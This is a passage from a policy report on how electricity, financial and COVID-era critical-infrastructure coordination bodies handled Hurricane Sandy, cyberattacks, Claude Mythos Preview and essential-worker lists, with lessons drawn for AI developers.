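Sandy came ashore near Atlantic City, New Jersey, on the evening of 29 October 2012. The usual figure for the blackout is 8.5 million customers, which adds together the peak outages in 21 states. The states peaked at different times, so slightly fewer customers may have been without power at once. Each customer is an account, so considerably more people were affected.

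The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricane Sandy Situation Report # 6* (2012) lists 6.25 million customers still without power on the morning of 31 October. Three days later the number was 2.58 million, according to *Hurricane Sandy Situation Report # 12* (2012). By 7 November it had fallen to about 650,000, or 8% of the original total (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012). A second storm then cut off power to more than 150,000 customers.

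The U.S. Department of Energy's *Overview of Response to Hurricane Sandy-Nor'easter and Recommendations for Improvement* (2013) says that within two weeks of Sandy's landfall, utilities had restored power to 99% of customers "who could receive power". That excludes buildings too badly damaged to reconnect. PSE&G, New Jersey's largest utility, said in T&D World that it had restored power to 96% of its customers after ten days.

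About 67,000 workers from 80 utilities took part, the largest such deployment until then. The Department of Energy got this figure from EEI, so it is the industry's own. FEMA (2013), the federal disaster agency, gave a similar figure of more than 70,000.

The federal contribution was much smaller. Three federal agencies that sell electricity from government dams sent 235 staff and roughly 200 pieces of equipment. The military also flew in 229 vehicles and 487 people. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that on 1 November, 12 C-17 and five C-5 transport planes began moving 632 tons of cargo from California to New York. The cargo included 69 vehicles from Southern California Edison, ten of them cherry pickers. The flights saved the crews days of driving across the country. But the passengers were less than 1% of the workforce, and utilities had already reconnected more than two million customers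 before the first plane took off.

### What the chief executives added

Most of the 67,000 workers came under mutual-aid agreements in which the council had no role. In *Superstorm Sandy* (2016), Paul Stockton called this system the "linchpin" of the recovery. He was the Pentagon official responsible for homeland defence during the storm, so he knew the government's role well and had no obvious reason to understate it.

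No utility can justify employing enough people to repair the damage from a storm that comes once in a generation, and the state commissions that approve its prices would object if it tried. Under the agreements, utilities outside the storm's path send crews to those inside it. The company that asks for help pays for it, and regulators can let it recover the money from customers. The Edison Electric Institute's agreement settles in advance who is liable, and any company can withdraw at any time.

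The chief executives mainly helped by obtaining things that only governments could provide. Senior Energy Department officials joined daily calls with them from the day before landfall, and the secretary of energy took part. These contacts led FEMA to give the industry a place in its national response centre. Officials and companies also agreed to prioritise fuel terminals and refineries, which could not operate without electricity. Federal and state agencies waived rules that would have delayed convoys at state borders. For the first time, utility trucks counted as emergency vehicles and could go to the front of fuel queues.

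Two utilities cannot order a military airlift or waive a state's road rules by contract. Executives pressed for these measures, but the Energy Department also credited President Obama's instruction that there be "zero tolerance for red tape".

No one can say how many days this saved. FEMA admitted that it had "struggled to analyze power-restoration data from previous disasters", an analysis it would have needed to judge whether the measures taken during Sandy worked. It also criticized the Energy Department, which it said "lacked the operational capability" to bring other agencies and companies fully into the effort. On 31 October Obama ordered a special task force to take on the problem, and FEMA judged that the task force met its objectives.

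Several problems persisted despite the daily calls. Utilities along the coast kept their own crews until they knew where the storm would hit. State officials who had never heard of the mutual-aid rules were confused when convoys arrived. Repairs to the electricity and fuel systems ran one after the other when they should have run in parallel, and New Jersey and New York had to ration petrol.

The warmest praise for the executives' role comes from a 2015 study by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), in which an unnamed official says that chief executives "cut to the heart" of a problem. But NIAC was not disinterested. Michael Wallace, the retired energy executive who led the study, was on the electricity council's steering committee by May 2016. Constance Lau, who ran Hawaiian Electric Industries and is listed as NIAC's chair in its *Meeting Minutes for the March 20, 2015 Quarterly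 Business Meeting* (2015), was also on the committee by then. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017) later advertised that NIAC had called it a model for other sectors.

The study's criticism of the partnership is more persuasive than its praise. In the early years, the executives and officials agreed to so many tasks that the partnership began to "bog down", and both sides struggled to find people to carry them out.

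The council had its first severe test in 2017, when Hurricanes Harvey and Irma struck within weeks of each other. According to the Edison Electric Institute's *From Superstorm Sandy to Today*, more than 10,000 workers responded to Harvey and more than 60,000 to Irma. The council led the coordination between chief executives and federal leaders, and joined daily calls with other sectors. Utilities and refineries coordinated their repairs, which they had failed to do in 2012. This suggests progress, but the paper is a trade association's account of its own work, published within weeks of the storms.

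EEI's members had also improved the crew-sharing system. Electric Perspectives' *Maintaining a Flexible and Effective Mutual Assistance System* explains that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy had required more crews than neighbouring companies could supply. In 2013 the members created a national framework for allocating crews, and later built shared software to do it. The council was therefore only one of several changes between 2012 and 2017, and nobody has separated its effect from those of the others.

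### Cyberattacks

On 23 December 2015 attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand. The United States responded mainly by trying to learn from the attack. Federal officials and NERC staff went to Ukraine to investigate, and in March 2016 the E-ISAC published a technical analysis with the SANS Institute, a security training company.

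The council set up its Cyber Mutual Assistance programme the same year. According to the American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026), a utility joins for free by naming a coordinator and signing a confidentiality agreement. After an attack, it can ask other members for advice, staff or equipment. They can refuse, and the utility reimburses those that help. Members also receive alerts, briefings and security tools and, according to the association, meet in person twice a year. By the council's own count in April 2026, the programme had more than 190 member organisations, which together served over 85% of American electricity and gas customers.

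These figures show who has joined, but not how often members have sent help. Neither the council's brochure nor APPA's explanation mentions any case in which one utility's specialists helped another recover from an attack. The omission is partly reasonable, since a victim may not want publicity and the members have promised confidentiality. But after ten years, outsiders cannot tell whether the programme has restored anyone's systems.

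Stockton, writing as the programme was taking shape, gave good reasons to expect difficulty. A line worker from California can restring a cable in New Jersey because the task is much the same everywhere, but industrial control systems differ from one utility to the next, and a visiting specialist may need training on a particular system before working on it. Crews also travelled to New Jersey knowing that Sandy would not hit California. During a national cyberattack, every chief executive would wonder whether their own company was next and have a strong reason to keep its specialists at home. Stockton suggested identifying recovery tasks that need less local knowledge, so that visitors could do those while the utility's own experts worked on the control systems.

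In September 2024, Hurricane Helene cut power to millions of customers across the Southeast, and criminals took advantage of the disruption to launch cyberattacks. NRECA's *Cybersecurity Panel at PowerXchange Urges Co-ops to Always Be Proactive* describes how attackers struck Edisto Electric Cooperative in South Carolina at 3 a.m., a day before the hurricane wrecked its equipment. A manager at NISC, a cooperative-owned technology company, said the company had helped with recoveries from eight attacks around the time of Helene and 11 over the whole year.

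Utilities thus have other sources of help with a cyberattack. NRECA has also described a ransomware attack on DMEA, a Colorado cooperative that relied on a response team provided by its insurer and then hired a security firm. These cases suggest that a small utility may first call a supplier it already knows and pays, though they do not show that the council's programme went unused.

The electricity council's record is more convincing on spreading warnings. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that much of the internet used for encryption. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC) reported that convening the chief executives over the flaw led to quick action across the industry. Sharing the warning did not require any company to give up staff it might need itself.

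### Why it works, and what AI developers share

The best evidence about the causes comes from the oil and gas industry, which faced the same storm and worked with the same federal department. The industry had no mutual-aid network comparable to the utilities'. The Energy Department attributed this to competition between the companies, antitrust law and uncertainty about whether such a network could work in that industry. An official told NIAC that the council of chief executives also did not suit oil and gas, since most of the industry's companies operate internationally and have different priorities.

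Local utilities have little reason to fear helping one another because each is usually the only supplier in its area. Consolidated Edison cannot take customers from a California utility while that utility's crews are helping in New York. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell similar services to the same customers, who can switch within minutes, so a developer that helps a rival back online gives up some of the business it would have gained from the outage.

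AI engineers are somewhat interchangeable and often move between the leading companies. But an engineer sent to repair a competitor's model would need access to some of the competitor's most valuable secrets. In this respect, AI developers are more like utilities after a cyberattack than utilities after a storm. There may also be no developer free to send help. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several, and every developer would then need its best engineers to work on its own models.

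Storms come nearly every year, so utilities get regular practice and have a reason to keep their agreements up to date. AI developers deal with misuse and software faults all the time, but they have never had to manage a large emergency together. Exercises can make up for some of that missing experience. The 2013 GridEx, for example, drew attention to the transformer problem without anybody losing power.

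Mandatory standards probably explain less of the industry's success in responding to storms than their supporters might expect. NERC became a regulator only in 2006, long after utilities began sharing crews, and its standards cover the high-voltage system, not the local lines that crews spend much of their time repairing. The standards matter more for cybersecurity, because they give utilities some assurance that their neighbours on the grid meet a minimum level of security. No federal body writes and enforces comparable technical standards for frontier models.

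AI developers have one clear advantage because there are only a few leading companies, while the electricity council has to represent thousands of utilities. The AI companies could pass on a warning like the one about Heartbleed very quickly. Like the utilities, they might also need help that only officials can give.

The two industries have already begun to talk. Earlier in 2026, federal officials urged utility executives and AI developers to discuss how new models that can find software flaws would affect the grid. Michael Coe, who works for both APPA and the council's secretariat, told S&P Global (2026) that utilities would need patches "just as quickly" as attackers could find the flaws. Developers could share warnings and patches in this way without lending one another staff. To lend staff, they would first need contracts like the utilities', with terms for payment, liability and what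 a visiting engineer was allowed to see.

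## What have the financial sector's crisis bodies delivered?

The financial sector divides its crisis work among three bodies: a council of firms, a committee of regulators and a centre that passes on threat warnings. None of the three can give a bank orders, but most of the regulators on the committee can themselves inspect firms, demand changes and impose penalties, so it is hard to tell how much of the sector's record comes from cooperation. The closest test so far of an established sector facing a frontier AI model came in April 2026, when officials warned the largest banks about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

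### The centre, the committee and the council

Financial firms founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, a year after Clinton's directive asked industries to create such centres. The Treasury, the sector's lead agency, is a member and treats FS-ISAC as its main channel for reaching the whole sector quickly, according to the department's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024).

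The Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), the sector's government coordinating council, is for regulators only. FBIIC's *Mission and History* traces the committee to the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks. American financial regulation is unusually fragmented, with separate agencies for national banks, credit unions, securities markets and derivatives, and state officials for insurers. FBIIC brings together 18 of these federal and state bodies under a Treasury chairman. FBIIC says that staff meet monthly and agency heads meet three times a year.

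Its private counterpart is the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), which represents trade associations, individual firms and financial utilities such as clearing houses. In a letter to banking regulators, the FSSCC (2017) gave 2002 as its founding year. It was legally formed in March 2003, when ASIS International (2003), an association of security professionals, announced it together with more than 20 other founding organisations. The council works mainly on policy, telling the Treasury what the industry wants and helping to write the sector's risk plan.

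A bank would call the centre about an intruder on its network and go through the council to object to a proposed security rule. The two are easy to confuse because FS-ISAC calls itself the council's "operational arm" and has supplied the council's executive director.

### What September 2001 taught

The attacks on the World Trade Center closed the American stock exchanges until 17 September. Damage to a nearby Verizon building cut telephone and data lines across Lower Manhattan, and some firms discovered that their main and backup lines ran through the same place. Bank of New York, which settled a large share of trades in government debt, had trouble communicating with its customers, and payments that other firms were counting on stopped arriving. On 12 September the Federal Reserve lent banks about $46 billion, many times the usual amount, to stop the cash shortage from spreading.

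Firms concluded that they needed to be able to reach one another and the government. American City & County's *Financial Services Set Disaster Preparedness Plan* describes communication as a critical lesson of that day and the FSSCC as the main channel the industry built in response.

Regulators also wanted firms to recover faster. In April 2003 the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published recovery targets. They asked the most important clearing organisations to aim to resume work within two hours of a disruption, and firms with a large role in key markets to aim for four. A council could have recommended the same targets, but it does not inspect those firms, as the agencies do.

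### Who calls whom

A serious cyberattack on a bank now sets off the following procedure.

1. **The bank tells its main federal regulator.** It must do so as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after deciding that the incident is serious enough to report. If a supplier's service to banks fails for four hours or more, or probably will, the supplier must alert each affected bank as soon as possible. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) sets out both duties. The 36 hours run from the bank's decision, so a bank that is still unsure what has happened has longer.

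2. **FS-ISAC warns other firms.** The bank chooses whether to send the centre its technical traces. The FBI and CISA notify other victims they know of, with the Treasury's help.

3. **The Treasury brings the regulators together.** A Treasury office of about 30 people runs FBIIC's incident protocol, through which the agencies compare what they know and agree on a common public message.

4. **A small group judges the danger to the system.** The Core Executive Response Group consists of trusted people from a few key firms and regulators. They work out how far the incident could spread, agree on priorities for the sector and coordinate what to tell the press.

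5. **Each regulator and firm then acts alone.** The Federal Reserve decides whether to lend, and the SEC whether to suspend trading. A failing bank's supervisor decides whether to close it. The bank's own managers decide whether to disconnect a system.

The Core Executive Response Group is the sector's closest equivalent to a crisis cabinet, but the U.S. Treasury states that the group does not "prescribe response actions for its members or others". The Treasury's description also gives no deadline for the third and fourth steps. Their speed depends on people knowing whom to call, and one purpose of the Treasury's Hamilton exercises is to make sure they do. One exercise, reported in FedScoop's *Bank regulators briefed on Treasury-led cyber drill*, tested how a cyber incident might affect financial stability.

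### The attacks on bank websites, 2012 to 2013

In September 2012 a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic. In 2016 the Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the campaign and said their employers had worked for the Iranian government. According to the indictment, the attacks began on a small scale in late 2011, lasted until mid-2013 and hit 46 organisations, most of them financial, on at least 176 days. Traffic reached 140 gigabits per second on some days. Hundreds of thousands of customers were at times unable to log in to their accounts, but the attacks did not alter balances or move money.

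FS-ISAC raised its threat level from "elevated" to "high" on 19 September 2012. The attackers also announced their targets in advance. The following week, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC each knew which day they would be hit, but customers of all three still had trouble logging in.

The banks mostly lacked the capacity to absorb or filter so much traffic and had to buy that capacity from specialist companies. Sharing information helped them use it well, since a bank attacked on Tuesday could describe the traffic to one that expected an attack on Wednesday. This description was more useful than a general alert, and the first bank lost nothing by sharing it. Customers who could not log in for an afternoon were unlikely to move their accounts, so rival banks had little to gain from one another's outages.

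Some help could come only from the government, as after Hurricane Sandy. American diplomats asked about 120 countries to cut off malicious traffic from computers on their territory. The FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day security clearances for a classified briefing on who was behind the attacks, but not until spring 2013, more than six months after the main campaign began. The attacks stopped around the time of Iran's presidential election that June, so better defences may not be the only reason they ended.

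### A broker without its computers

ICBC Financial Services, the New York brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, settled trades in US government debt for other firms. On 8 November 2023, ransomware forced it to disconnect much of its network, and staff sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Because the firm could not complete its payments normally, it temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled its settlements. The debt was far more than the firm's capital, and its Chinese parent had to put in money.

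The firm said it had cleared the Treasury trades made on the day of the attack and the next day's short-term loans backed by government bonds. The wider market kept working. Some traders blamed the attack for weak demand at an auction of 30-year bonds on 9 November, but investors had other reasons to stay away.

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, held calls with its members, and the Treasury said it was in contact with firms and regulators. The calls presumably helped trading partners reroute business and limited rumours. But the parent's cash and BNY Mellon's willingness to carry the debt did more to contain the damage, and no sector council could have supplied either.

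Security researchers suspected that the attackers had entered through a known flaw in Citrix equipment, for which Citrix had released a fix on 10 October. If they were right, the firm had left the fix uninstalled for four weeks, despite the warnings in circulation and the regulators' power to examine the firm.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Some bank employees could not log in, and some customers had trouble with online accounts. The main American stock exchanges opened on time, and the Federal Reserve's payment services ran normally. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the banks in the Fortune 500 lost $1.15 billion, more than any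 other industry except health care.

The crisis bodies had less to add during the CrowdStrike outage, because there was no attacker to identify and CrowdStrike sent repair instructions directly to its customers. The bodies could usefully confirm that the outage was an accident and check that the payment and clearing systems still worked. They published little about what they did.

The outage also showed that competitors may all depend on the same outside company. Federal Reserve economists have found that nearly all large American financial institutions share many critical cloud and security suppliers. The Treasury had already been working on this problem through a steering group on cloud services, led jointly by agency heads and bank chief executives.

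### Sheltered Harbor

Banks have prepared a way for customers to reach their money if their bank's computers can't be repaired quickly. The idea came out of the Hamilton exercises in 2015, which raised the possibility that an attack could destroy a bank's account records along with its ordinary backups. Customers of other banks might then rush to withdraw their own savings. The industry created Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit subsidiary of FS-ISAC, to prevent such a run.

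Each night a participating bank copies its essential account data into a standard format, encrypts it, and stores it in a vault that nobody can alter, separate from the bank's network. The bank also arranges for another institution, or a company that processes accounts for banks, to act as its restoration platform. After a disaster, the platform loads the data so customers can see their balances and make basic transactions while the bank rebuilds its systems.

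Sheltered Harbor says its participants held about 70% of American deposit accounts around 2020. No bank is publicly known to have needed the vault in an emergency, so the evidence that it works comes from tests. The vault only protects records, so it would not provide money to an insolvent bank and would not have settled ICBC's trades.

Competitors accept the arrangement because it requires little of them. They agree on the file format beforehand, and the host sees a rival's customer data only in an emergency, under a contract. AI developers would find the arrangement harder to copy because their models do not behave exactly alike, whereas an account balance means the same thing at every bank. No developer would give a competitor its trained model, either. AI developers' customers can do some of this preparation themselves. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* advises financial firms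 to keep their AI-based testing and repair processes portable so they do not depend on a single provider.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find previously unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws first. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners.

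On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The meeting came together quickly partly because many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. Anthropic had also briefed officials before the announcement.

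The meeting did not require the sector's councils. It took place after CIPAC ended and before ANCHOR-CI began, when officials could brief the banks but had no protected way to ask them for joint advice. Nobody has said whether this affected the meeting's form.

Five chief executives are also a small part of the industry. The OCC alone supervises 961 banks, and 695 of them have less than $1 billion in assets. General advice for these firms came on 19 April in FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), 12 days after the announcement. FS-ISAC told them to:

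- repair internet-facing systems first, and fix serious flaws in days, not weeks;
- assume that attackers will exploit every known flaw;
- remove software that its maker no longer supports;
- prepare to isolate a system quickly, even if this interrupts service;
- use whatever AI models they already had to look for flaws.

The updated advisory shortened the target time for repairs to "hours or days" and reduced how far banks' software may lag behind the current release from two major versions to one. FS-ISAC learned from members with access to frontier models and passed the lessons to members without access. Small banks would have had difficulty getting this knowledge elsewhere so soon. But the advisory has no data on how many members meet the new targets, and a small bank that relies on a supplier's software has to wait for the supplier to repair it.

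Twelve days was quick for an industry body, but withholding Mythos gave banks and other defenders a head start of only weeks. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) compared results from the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos completed 68.6% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, completed 71.4%. The researchers estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos, and about a fifth as much with some other leading models.

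The Treasury's other work was slower and more general. A joint FBIIC and FSSCC project on AI had ended in February, before Mythos, and the Treasury published six resources from it (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*). On 27 April the department held a cybersecurity roundtable, the third in a series about AI. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) lists participants' requests, including consistent rules on reporting incidents and "non-punitive approaches" to firms that report promptly, but records no decisions. In July the Treasury took charge of Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

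Other countries responded in similar ways. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April. In Britain, a standing group of authorities and firms discussed the new models and then stated publicly that the industry was "prepared for these developments" (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on the flaws Mythos had found.

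Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticizes the Washington meeting's informality in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, writing that it produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". Officials later confirmed the meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett discussed it on television that week, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, mentioned it in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). But Shah is right that the missing record matters. If one of the five banks suffers an attack, shareholders may argue that its directors ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and nobody will be able to show exactly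 what the warning was.

Shah proposes that officials send a confidential written summary to the banks that attend such a meeting, and that each bank's board consider it. Officials may resist because lawyers can demand written records and because a record limits what regulators can do later. The summary would still be worthwhile because it would take little effort to write, and the legal privilege for bank examinations could keep it confidential.

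Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, made a larger complaint in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June. She wrote that the Treasury and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access to the model while continuing to loosen bank supervision. Warren generally opposes the administration's financial policy, and her description omits the roundtables. She is more persuasive on supervision, since a warning does not oblige a bank to fix anything.

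### Would the councils work without the regulators?

Banking regulators have powers that the councils lack. The OCC sets security standards, sends examiners to check whether banks meet them, rates each bank's technology and requires corrections. The banks it supervises hold 67% of U.S. bank assets. Under the Bank Service Company Act, the OCC can also examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks.

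Regulators have also strengthened the cooperative bodies. In November 2014 they jointly recommended that the financial institutions they supervise take part in FS-ISAC. FS-ISAC's reach probably comes partly from banks' wish to satisfy their supervisors, whose recommendations are hard to ignore.

Strong regulators can also discourage candour. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that gives Gold Eagle details of its software flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Banks also resent unequal reporting duties. They must report a serious incident within 36 hours, whereas regulators have promised, in an unenforceable memo, to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own data within 72 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The banks' concern about their data is reasonable, since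 inspectors rated the Federal Reserve Board's own information security programme "not effective" in a 2025 assessment (eWeek, *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits*).

The two influences cannot be fully separated because the same banks have had both councils and examiners throughout. The cases suggest that the cooperative bodies helped most with speed and shared knowledge, as in the website attacks and the advice after Mythos. Regulators probably did more to make banks spend money on backup sites and security staff before a crisis. Sheltered Harbor is the best evidence for what the industry can do voluntarily, although it grew out of Treasury-led exercises.

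Cutbacks in bank supervision may already be testing how much credit the councils deserve for banks' security. In October 2025 two banking agencies proposed to let examiners act on a security weakness only if it was "likely" to cause a bank material financial harm, or already had. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a further call from Warren to abandon such limits. Flaws that nobody has yet exploited, the kind that models like Mythos find, may not meet the new standard. If banks repair these flaws more slowly while FS-ISAC's warnings stay as good as before, the examiners deserved more of the credit than the councils.

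A council of AI developers would start with only the cooperative half of this arrangement. That may be too little because, as Aldasoro and colleagues explain, a firm that finds and discloses a flaw bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others that use the same software. Firms therefore tend to do less of this work than the system needs. A council can make disclosure easier but, unlike an examiner, can't insist on it. Banking regulators might be able to examine an AI developer under the Bank Service Company Act if it performed covered services for banks, but they would examine only that work, not the safety of its models for everyone else.

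## How were the sector structures used in the COVID-19 pandemic?

When governors began closing businesses in March 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, they had to decide which workers to exempt. CISA gave them a list based on the critical infrastructure sectors. The list had no legal force of its own, but within a month 31 states had referred to it in their orders. Officials later used it to plan who should receive protective equipment, tests and vaccines first. It worked less well for that purpose because, even by the lower estimate, it covered about two in five American workers.

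### From sectors to jobs

In coronavirus guidelines issued on 16 March, Trump told people in critical infrastructure industries, "as defined by the Department of Homeland Security", that they had a "special responsibility" to keep to their normal work schedule. The department had defined sectors but not jobs, so a supermarket cashier could not easily tell whether the instruction applied to them.

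CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, issued a list of essential jobs three days later. *Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response* (Krebs, 2020) sorted the work into 14 categories that roughly followed the sectors. The jobs ranged from respiratory therapists to "blockchain managers" in food distribution. Krebs wrote that the list was meant to be "overly inclusive" and asked companies and officials to suggest changes. CISA then revised it repeatedly.

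| Version | Date in 2020 | Days after first list | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 March | 0 | 14 categories of essential work |
| 2.0 | 28 March | 9 | New categories for commercial facilities, housing and hygiene; firearms businesses; many more suppliers |
| 3.0 | 17 April | 29 | Contractors, home movers and sellers of garden products; advice on protective equipment and sick leave |
| 4.0 | 18 August | 152 | School and university staff; advice on ranking workplace risks and sharing out scarce supplies |

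There were also intermediate versions on 23 March and 19 May, and a Version 4.1 that left the list largely unchanged.

Version 2.0 made the list much longer. Hogan Lovells' *Assessment of CISA "Memorandum on identification of essential critical infrastructure workers"* (2020) lists optometrists, coffin makers, bicycle mechanics and dry cleaners among the additions. CISA also added staff who had to be on site to keep remote-working software running. WilmerHale's *COVID-19* (2020) describes Version 3.0 as the start of an effort to reopen the economy safely, and as another "substantial expansion" in the number of workers covered.

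### Who asked for the changes

It is hard to tell how much the sector councils contributed. Security Magazine's *CISA Releases Version 3.0 of Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* reports that Krebs attributed Version 3.0 to "feedback we received". CISA's *Identifying Critical Infrastructure During COVID-19* (2020) says the agency consulted "government and industry" on Version 4.0, but does not link any change to a particular council. The councils were active, though. For example, the electricity council wrote a resource guide for power companies, and NASEO, an association of state energy officials, mentioned the guide in its advice to governors.

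Requests from trade associations and lobbyists are easier to trace. The lists of 19 and 23 March left out the firearms industry, as Everytown (2020), a gun control group, pointed out when it objected to the industry's inclusion. On 24 March there were reports that the industry's trade association was pressing the White House. Three days later, Gun Owners of America's *CISA Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce Should Be Amended* (2020) put the request to CISA directly. Version 2.0 came out the next day and covered gun makers, gun shops and shooting ranges. The trade association, NSSF (2020), thanked the administration and said the two had been "working closely". The timing makes it likely, though not certain, that lobbying decided the matter.

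The evidence that lobbying got laundromats onto the list is weaker. *What makes a business essential?* (Natter, 2020) reports that a New York company, Laundrylux, hired a well-connected Washington lobbying firm at the end of March to get the industry added. CISA added laundromats on 28 March, so the lobbyists had very little time to influence the decision. Several states had already exempted laundromats, hardware stores and real estate services by then, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Response to COVID-19* (2020), and CISA may have copied them. Lobbying also did not always work. Coal companies got onto the list after CISA left coal off the first version, but the alcohol industry was still waiting for a national designation in mid-April.

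In a letter of 31 March, Bennie Thompson, the Democrat who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, commended CISA for acting early but asked which companies it had consulted on the list and whether the gun industry had approached it (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2020). He set a deadline of 14 April. The committee's Democrats published a second letter on 15 April, in which he asked what had become of CISA's response and requested the names of everyone who had lobbied for each category.

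Thompson's questions would have been easier to answer if the requests had come through the councils. CIPAC was still in force, and CISA kept records of its meetings, while a lobbyist's call to the White House leaves no such record. The councils would have had their own interests, since their members were the companies that wanted to stay open.

### State orders gave the list its force

Krebs wrote in the first memo that the list was not "a federal directive or standard". He made the point more strongly in Version 2.0, which he retitled an "Advisory Memorandum" and which told states and cities to "add or subtract" categories as they saw fit. If a governor had closed a business, CISA's view that it was essential did not allow it to reopen.

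Penalties for violating the orders came from state law and varied widely. A violation could bring a fine of $25 to $500 in Alabama and up to a year in prison in Alaska. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled the state's order unenforceable on 13 May, which made CISA's list only advisory there again.

Cleary Gottlieb found that by 30 June, 47 states and the District of Columbia had ordered non-essential businesses to close. The orders in 31 of those states and the District incorporated CISA's guidance. The other 16 states decided for themselves what to close or keep open. Many of the 31 also added their own categories, and counties did much the same, according to County News.

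States used the list in different ways. On the day CISA published Version 1.0, California exempted everyone who worked in the 16 sectors. Delaware wrote much of that version into its order, then told a state agency to consider CISA's advice when making changes. In a 15 April review of state orders, WilmerHale counted nine states that had adopted Version 2.0 in full. Michigan used the list but stated that its order did not adopt anything CISA published after 19 March, so the agency could not widen the state's exemptions by revising the list.

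States using the same list could still treat the same job differently. Although Michigan and Massachusetts both incorporated CISA's guidance, in April recreational marijuana shop workers could go to work in Michigan but not in Massachusetts.

Companies with sites in several states disliked this. On 25 March, dozens of trade associations, including the Vinyl Siding Institute, asked the president, governors and mayors for uniform definitions. *CISA Significantly Expands List of 'Essential Critical Infrastructure' Workers* (Baksh, 2020) reports that technology associations urged state and foreign governments to classify their industry's workers as CISA had. The law firm Pillsbury noted that CISA used Version 3.0 to ask local governments to follow their state's policy or coordinate with their neighbours.

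Regulators and employers helped make the list usable. On 27 March the Federal Reserve advised the banks it supervises to give essential staff a letter explaining why they needed to reach their workplace, with CISA's guidance attached. A bank technician stopped on the way to a data centre could then show the letter.

CISA later wrote that its common approach had "undoubtedly enhanced" the resilience of the country's infrastructure. CISA was judging its own work, but the claim is plausible. Governors had to write closure orders within days, and few of their staff could have known which chemical supplier a water plant depended on. The list gave them a starting point, and companies could cite it when an order left them out. States would probably have differed more without it.

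### Who should get masks and vaccines first?

By August CISA judged that most essential workers could get to work, and it gave the list a new purpose. In Version 4.0 it advised employers to rank jobs by risk, using factors such as whether people worked indoors, how close together they were and for how long. It also suggested using the list to plan who would get protective equipment, tests and vaccines if these ran short.

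Vaccines arrived in December but were in short supply. Brandon Wales, by then CISA's acting director, promoted the August list again without changing it in *Advisory Memorandum on Ensuring Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers' Ability to Work* (Wales, 2020). He noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had cited the list in its vaccination playbook as "one framework" for states to use. Federal vaccine advisers also recommended priority for workers in critical infrastructure and the highest-risk industries, according to *COVID-19 vaccination requirements, encouragement and hesitancy among non-health care, non-congregate workers*, a survey of workers in Chicago.

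The list covered too many workers to settle who should get priority. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, estimated that it included as many as 62 million workers, or about 41% of the 152 million people on non-farm payrolls in February 2020. LMI Institute's *Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers* puts the number at more than 100 million. The estimates differ partly because essential-worker lists seldom used the government's standard classification of occupations, so researchers had to decide which jobs matched.

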